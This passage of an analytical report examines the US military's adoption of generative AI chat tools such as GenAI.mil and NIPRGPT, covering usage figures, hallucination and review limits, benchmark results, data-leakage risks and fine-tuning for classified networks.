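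The later figures conflict. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports a 22 September speech in which James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still gave the total as 1.7 million and estimated that half a million people used the platform almost every day. Two days later, the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total since the platform's launch. Mazol may have been repeating July's number, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

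Mazol also said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. NIPRGPT alone had passed 80,000 users by about September 2024, so the January figure was probably higher, and growth since then was probably slower than he suggested.

User totals include people who tried the tool once. In May 2026, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is an average of about 44 prompts per user in over five months, or roughly two a week. Heavy users presumably wrote most of the prompts, so the typical user wrote fewer than the average.

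Many people also had a reason to log in whether or not the tool helped them. At the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce, in a message quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, to start using the tool at once and make it part of their daily work. Half a million daily users would be better evidence, since people rarely return every day to something useless, but would not show how much time they save or whether their work improves.

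### Few measurements of benefit

The Pentagon could measure the benefit without much difficulty by giving a tool to some randomly chosen offices a few months before others, then comparing how long the same work takes and how many errors reviewers find. When GenAI.mil opened, the computer scientist Jim Purtilo said in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon’s New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate* (2025) that it would be a missed opportunity if nobody studied the effects in detail. Neither Signal's articles nor the Pentagon's announcements about these tools report such a comparison.

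Officials' assessments were still mixed in November 2026. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, praised AI for recognising targets, which depends largely on images rather than chat. He said language models help with research and searching data, but vendors have repeatedly overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which he said "doesn't exist today." Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, found AI most useful for relieving people of low-value work in areas such as personnel and logistics. Neither official gave figures. Their views fit Moore's experience at Central Command two years earlier, when language models were already good at sorting and summarising but people still had to make the judgement.

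Outsiders now have fewer people to ask for results. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a presidential order requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and does not reflect any technical advance. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not provide an updated list of the office's leaders.

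## Wrong answers and leaked data

The military's chat tools carry two main risks. Someone can act on a wrong answer, and staff can enter information that later reaches people who should not have it. These risks have different causes and need different remedies. For example, moving a chatbot to a secure network does not make its answers more accurate.

### The wrong data for an Apache

In AFCEA's report on the launch of Ask Sage, Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave an example of the first problem. The Army office that manages aircraft programmes was working on an aviation-safety tool. The first batch of data came from open sources and included "a lot of great data from NASA", but this was "not very relevant to an Apache", the Army's attack helicopter. The Army had to rebuild the model around data on military aviation safety.

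This error came from unsuitable sources rather than a hallucination. The tool could have repeated its sources perfectly and still given bad advice. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) calls an answer faithful if it matches its sources and factual if it is true. A summary of a NASA document on how an airliner should handle an engine failure could be faithful, but it might seriously endanger a helicopter crew that followed it.

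Better data was the right remedy for this kind of error. Retrieval alone would not have helped, because the software would have fetched and cited the NASA documents. Retrieval works better against invented statements. Signal does not quote a wrong answer from the aviation tool or say whether any pilot or mechanic saw one.

### Can reviewers catch the mistakes?

Garciga responded to worries about errors by telling Signal that "the attorneys are really good at catching [mistakes]", that contract officers are too, and that their corrections help the Army refine the models. He mentioned "polls", but Signal gives no figures from them.

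The Army knows only about the mistakes somebody noticed. An error that every lawyer missed would not appear in a poll of lawyers. The Army could insert known errors into a set of drafts and count how many the reviewers find, but Signal does not mention such a test.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, is more sceptical. She argues that human review "is not always a meaningful mitigation", because a model may draw on thousands of data points and nobody can check them all to see whether its conclusion is wrong.

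Garciga and Khlaaf could both be right, because they have different work in mind. A lawyer can check a contract clause against the regulation in a few minutes, but an analyst can't check a summary of thousands of reports that quickly. The time available also matters, even for simple documents. The three people who updated 30,000 position descriptions had about 40 seconds for each.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust automated output too much and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers have found it in several areas, including AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the tool's design and whether users are held accountable for the result.

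The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), which Garciga signed, tells users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and holds them responsible for any product or decision the tool helped with. But it is hard to keep distrusting a tool that is usually right. At AFCEA's TechNet Cyber conference in May 2025, Col. Dennis Katolin of the Marines' cyber command compared an AI to a colleague with a good record, whose homework one might not check, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes More Uses for AI—with Guardrails*. Katolin was arguing for training with the tools, but his comparison also shows how a rare error can go unnoticed.

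Higher output makes this worse. Suppose an office handles 10 documents a month, one in ten contains a serious error, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. About one error a year gets through. If a chat tool raises the output to 100 documents, as in Garciga's example of the backlog, about one error a month gets through at the same catch rate. If the reviewers are rushed and catch only 70%, about three a month get through. A tool that made fewer errors than the staff would offset some of this, but Signal gives no error rate for either.

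### Tests on military tasks

The most detailed evidence on planning comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test by Scale AI, which said in 2024 that it would build tests of language models for the Pentagon. *MA-Bench* gave 20 models the documents for ten invented crises and asked them to write a mission analysis, in which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. An AI judge checked the analyses against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts.

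The best model got 62% right. On average, models included 58% of the points stated in a single document but only 33% of those they had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions and fewer than 2% were clearly wrong or unsupported statements, though 28% were unclassified. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes from a list the experts had prepared, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

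The omissions are a problem for Garciga's argument. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A quick read-through of the brief would miss omissions like this, which are the most common kind of failure. To catch them, a reviewer would have to know the documents, and the longest set has 243,000 characters, or nearly three hours of reading. That would still save a lot of time if a planning team needed a week or more to write the brief by hand.

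The study has no human-written briefs for comparison, so 62% could be better or worse than a typical staff would manage. Experts are also an imperfect standard, since four trained planners who graded the same 190 points split two against two on 26 of them.

The same caution applies to a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, which Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarises. Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%, and Keith concluded that decision-makers cannot blindly trust such models on strategy. These figures measure agreement with one team's judgements, so they can't be read as error rates. Scholars often disagree about what a state wanted from a war, and a second human team might not have matched the first. Today's models are also much stronger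 than the ones Keith tested.

John Borek and Seth Marcotte tested Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on intelligence analysis. They rated the output on the US intelligence community's scale and compared it with human analysts' work. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models scored best on qualities such as clear argument and relevance, but struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. A reviewer would therefore get a readable text with few signs of which parts to check.

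Models do better when a question has a definite answer. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test on military rules, the best models were more than 93% accurate in most categories, and weaker ones mostly scored between 69% and 84%. Even strong models did worse on questions about the treatment of prisoners.

These results support the preference of Col. John Picklesimer, who commands an Air Force cyber wing. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was more comfortable having NIPRGPT summarise a defined set of data than asking it open-ended questions. He also said he had not noticed it hallucinating, which may mean that it rarely did or that its mistakes were convincing.

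Software can do part of the checking. HemingwAI, a tool from the contractor ASRC Federal, splits an answer into claims and searches a set of reference documents for each one. It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Adams and Banerjee, who work for the company, report that it detected hallucinations 11% to 21% better than a small language model alone. In a demonstration with Army doctrine, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The tool flagged this and pointed to the page with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

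In another answer, the tool could verify 18 of 22 claims, so it displayed a confidence score of 81.8%. The score measures how much of the answer the documents support. If the reference documents had been NASA's, the tool could have given a score of 100% to advice that was useless for an Apache. The tool also uses a small language model to rate how complete an answer is, but the company does not report how often the model detects omissions.

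### How information gets out

When a soldier pastes a document into a public chatbot, the text goes to the servers of the company that runs the chatbot. The company usually stores the conversation, at least for a time. Some of its employees may be able to read it, and so may a hacker who breaks into the company's systems or steals the soldier's password. Depending on the service and its settings, the company may also train later models on the text, and those models could then repeat parts of it to other users.

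A soldier who deletes a chat cannot be sure that every copy is gone. "Once it's in, it's part of the system," says Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

Information can also become more sensitive as it accumulates. A fuel order, a list of cancelled leave and a port booking may each be harmless, but together they could reveal when a unit will deploy. Someone who enters them into the same account over several weeks may never notice the risk.

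A government-hosted tool keeps the text on servers that the military controls or has approved, restricts who can log in and records what they do. That removes much of the danger from outside companies. But a user can still enter a secret document on an unclassified network, and a colleague with access can still misuse the stored text. The accumulation problem may get worse, because staff put more into a tool they consider safe.

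### The Space Force pause

The Space Force was among the first to act on these worries. In a memo on 29 September 2023, its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, barred personnel from using government data in web-based generative AI tools without specific approval. She cited "data aggregation risks", according to International Business Times' *US Space Force Temporarily Halts Use Of ChatGPT-Like AI Tools, Here's Why*. She also predicted that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce" and planned to issue new guidance within 30 days.

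The pause affected about 500 Ask Sage users. The company's chief executive, Chaillan, complained to Costa and other officials that the decision would put the United States years behind China, and said that his platform already met the security requirements. But according to a Bloomberg report republished by Stars and Stripes (2023), the Pentagon had said that July only that its agencies could temporarily authorise Ask Sage for unclassified information fit for public release. The company was still seeking permission to handle controlled information.

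Chaillan's better argument was that bans push people towards their own devices, where the military can't see what they do. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, he warned that this creates "more shadow IT and more cyber risk". He was selling the alternative, but others shared the concern. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that the Air Force created NIPRGPT partly to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorised systems. The Army's 2024 guidance discouraged commands from banning generative AI, and in May 2025 an Army official said that keeping generative AI work off personal accounts was a priority. None of them said how many people had used personal accounts.

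### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

The Army blocked NIPRGPT and at least one other early government tool from its networks less than a year after discouraging bans. Garciga told Breaking Defense that NIPRGPT had been "great for training", but that its security was not good enough for personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. He did not say that any data had leaked. He was also concerned about record-keeping. The Army has to preserve official records and release some of them to the public on request, and this still applies when staff use a chatbot.

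The Department of the Air Force defended NIPRGPT's security in its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), saying that independent assessors had examined the tool and a certified Pentagon team had staged test attacks on it. NIPRGPT ran at Impact Level 5, with protections for controlled unclassified information (CUI). The rules prohibited staff from entering classified information. They also prohibited personal information, health records and export-controlled data, even though much of this counts as CUI.

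The dispute was therefore probably more about how the Army wanted to use NIPRGPT than about whether it was secure in general. A personnel office needs a tool that can process personal information, and the Air Force's rules did not allow that. Outsiders cannot determine whether NIPRGPT was secure because the details of its security are CUI.

The Air Force logged and could inspect users' activity on the system, but other users couldn't see uploaded documents unless the uploader shared them. Users had to check every answer for accuracy and watch for information that became more sensitive when combined.

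Six months before the Army's block, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024) approved NIPRGPT for CUI on the unclassified network and CamoGPT for both that network and the secret one, SIPRNet. It suggested modest uses, such as drafting awards and summarising reports. It warned that the tools could produce "misleading, inaccurate, or entirely incorrect results" and required human review of the results before anyone used them.

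That message is no longer in force. The current rules make GenAI.mil the Marines' default but still allow other approved systems such as CamoGPT, according to Semper Admin Portal's *CamoGPT and Other Approved AI Tools*, a guide to Marine Corps regulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine was therefore too sweeping when it called GenAI.mil "the only approved AI platform" in February 2026.

When NIPRGPT closed, users had to save their own work because the Air Force gave them no export tool, and the Pentagon's directive did not make clear what would happen to the data left behind, DefenseScoop reported. Government hosting had kept that data away from AI companies but had not determined how long it would be kept or who would manage it.

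### Fine-tuning for classified networks

Signal's most detailed article on secret data is a guest piece, AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. Its author, Brandon Stackpole, manages a programme at the Army's 7th Signal Command that uses commercial technology for classified communications, and is studying for a master's degree in AI. The article is undated but mentions GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later.

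Stackpole argues that putting ChatGPT in a SCIF, a secure room for highly classified intelligence, would be "a security nightmare". That is true of the public service, which needs an internet connection, but a company can install a commercial model on a closed network, so the risk is not a reason to reject commercial models altogether. Stackpole's own plan starts from a general model "like GPT-5".

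Under the plan, developers first train the model on unclassified military material, so that it learns the vocabulary and how to structure a briefing. They then move it to a network with no internet connection and train it on a large classified library. Finally, analysts with security clearances correct and rank its answers, and the developers use these ratings to train it further. To prevent hallucinations, Stackpole adds retrieval. The model must find and cite documents that contain the answer, and "isn't allowed to answer from memory".

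Training a model on military material improves its specialised knowledge. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on public US military documents and news, in a project funded mostly by the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems. The model's score on 973 multiple-choice questions about defence rose from 72% to 86%. But GPT-5 scored 92% without this training. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper by a company that sells military AI, reports that the company's small model matched GPT-5 on military tasks. Small models also have the advantage that they can run on a soldier's own device.

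The evidence on false answers is much less encouraging. The *SALUTE* model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose only from 51% to 52%. Training can even make models less accurate. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of facts they had already learned and facts that were new to them. Accuracy on other previously learned facts fell by about 15 percentage points, but it stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites several other controlled studies that found more hallucinations after training on unfamiliar facts.

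The cause appears to be interference between similar items. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning about places with random codes for names caused almost no damage. Stackpole's second step might run into this problem, because a classified library is full of new facts about ships, units and places whose names resemble ones the model already knows. The risk is uncertain, since Kaplan and colleagues used short questions and answers rather than long documents. They also found that penalising the model during training for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself shrinks the loss to about two points.

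Fine-tuning can reduce errors more directly when it teaches a model how to use documents. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) trained a model to ignore fictitious documents among those it received, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 98%. Real but unsuitable documents, like NASA's in the Apache case, may be harder to recognise.

Retrieval is the more promising part of Stackpole's plan for accuracy, but he overstates what it can do. Telling a model not to answer from memory does not remove what it has learned, and a model can cite a real document and still misread it. Stackpole also writes that the classified library becomes the model's "entire world", but the *SALUTE* model kept nearly all its general knowledge after military training.

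Retrieval also has an advantage over fine-tuning in keeping information secret. The software can check a user's clearance before it fetches a document, but no such check exists for what a fine-tuned model has learned. Stackpole relies on the closed network to ensure that "nothing leaks". The network would keep the information off the internet but would not stop an analyst from seeing material meant for a different team.

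Stackpole gives no test results, and neither he nor Garciga says how often a tool was wrong. Signal's freely available articles mention hallucinations, unsuitable data and the danger of public chatbots, but don't give error rates or a count of leaks. The details of the Space Force pause, the Army's block and the data left on NIPRGPT come from other outlets, though Signal may have covered them in subscriber-only issues.
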